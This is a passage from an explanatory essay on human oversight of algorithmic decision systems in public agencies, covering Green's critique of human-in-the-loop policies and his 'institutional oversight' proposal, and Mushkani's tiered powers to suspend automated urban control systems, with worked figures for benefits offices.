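Green doubts that training and better screens can fix human oversight. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that people keep their discretion, including all ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input.

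He argues that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a superficial human step. A right to human review requires people to ask for help after the harm has occurred, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Discretion often fails because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

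The policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it, but they suggest that officials should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong outputs, and that algorithms draw officials' attention to the factors they emphasise. He also points out that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to judge the quality of its predictions.

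Green also argues that these policies make faulty systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and a judge has no reason to consult it if it may not change any.

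Human oversight can also shift blame away from the people who chose the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible. He adds that even perfect overseers would not make every system acceptable, because a facial recognition system that never misidentified anyone could still expand surveillance. Good oversight would make it harder to argue that such a system should not be used at all.

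He therefore proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must publish a written justification before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency must rule out uses that violate fundamental rights, then consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and whether rigorous, open tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. A trustworthy algorithm can do most of the decision-making when little judgement is needed. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

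An agency that wants people to oversee an algorithm must show that they can do so. Green recommends running laboratory experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, and continuing to monitor the system once it is in use. Testing the algorithm alone would not be enough. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) found on a benchmark dataset that an overseer could significantly change the results even with a limited number of rejections.

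Finally, the public or a democratically accountable body must approve the agency's case. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests inviting public comments and requiring the agency to respond to them.

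Approving a system does not correct its wrong outputs. A council might sensibly approve a system that is wrong in 5% of cases if its staff were wrong in 10%, but 50 of every 1,000 claimants would still receive a wrong decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban agree with Green that an agency should first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate, but they also want people involved in individual decisions.

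Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. He does not propose simply removing it, and he cites the Allegheny workers who overrode many faulty scores. He also argues that if officials regularly need to reject an algorithm's outputs, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is good advice for a recurring fault, such as an undercounted rent, but it does not help with a rare fact like the professor's broken leg, which no one would build into a formula. An agency that followed Green's proposal would still need a way to correct an output that a claimant's documents prove wrong. If tests found that its officials performed like those in Office B, it could have specialist reviewers make these corrections.

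The evidence behind his first criticism may also apply less widely than he suggests. Some of the experiments he cites used laypeople, and a later survey found weaker evidence of automation bias in studies that gave experts realistic tasks. But this uncertainty supports his demand that each agency test its own officials.

### Suspending a whole system

Even officials who catch most errors cannot keep up with a fault that affects thousands of people at once, so someone needs the power to stop the system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's definition of oversight requires actual power to modify a system, suspend it or end its use. The agency that runs the system usually has this power but may have a reason not to use it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could criticise the Australian department's delay in pausing automatic cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework, but his recommendations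 do not bind the department.

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, finds that rules such as the EU's AI Act and Canada's directive on automated decisions do not fully specify who outside the operating organisation may stop a system, or on what evidence. He proposes three powers for automated buildings, electricity networks and traffic lights:

- A duty engineer may stop the system for up to four hours if there is an immediate risk.
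- A municipal controller may pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross an agreed threshold.
- A civic board with community representatives may suspend it for up to 30 days if the harm is material, persistent or systemic. It must notify the public and require a plan to reduce the harm.

One measure that can trigger a pause is a disparity ratio:

disparity = (harm to a group ÷ its baseline) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their baseline)

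For electricity, harm is unserved energy and the baseline is demand. A benefits office could use wrongly stopped payments as the harm and the number of claimants as the baseline. If six in every 100 minority claimants and four in every 100 others had their payments wrongly stopped, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.5, above Mushkani's illustrative threshold of 1.2. The office would need the sample of re-decided cases to calculate this ratio, because its ordinary records do not identify which payments were wrongly stopped.

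In Mushkani's traffic simulation, switching to a fallback reduced pedestrians' median wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and increased vehicles' average delay by six seconds. In a simulated electricity shortage, the fallback lowered the disparity between protected and other customers from 5.61 to 0.69 without changing the total shortage. Both simulations used synthetic data, so they do not show that a civic board would act wisely or quickly in a real city. The time limits would need adjusting for benefits, since four hours may not be enough even to identify the affected claimants.

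Stopping a system safely requires something to replace it. For traffic lights, Mushkani's fallback is a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. Engineers test this timetable before the automated system goes live. In the benefits office, suspending software that stops payments would let payments continue, but suspending software that approves new claims could leave applicants with nothing. The office might then need to make provisional payments while officials decide the claims.

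England could withdraw its calculated exam grades within four days partly because schools had already submitted teachers' grades. Those grades were inflated, but students could use them for university admission. Australia's aged care system would be harder to suspend because the law requires delegates to use the level the algorithm assigns. Suspending it would require a legal power to set funding some other way.

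A manual fallback also needs enough officials who remember how to do the work. If a suspended system produced 1,000 proposals a month and each case took 40 minutes to decide by hand, the office would need almost five full-time officials. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns of a cycle of deskilling when a system takes over a task and people move to checking its results. Having officials regularly decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's output would keep them in practice and measure how many errors their colleagues catch.
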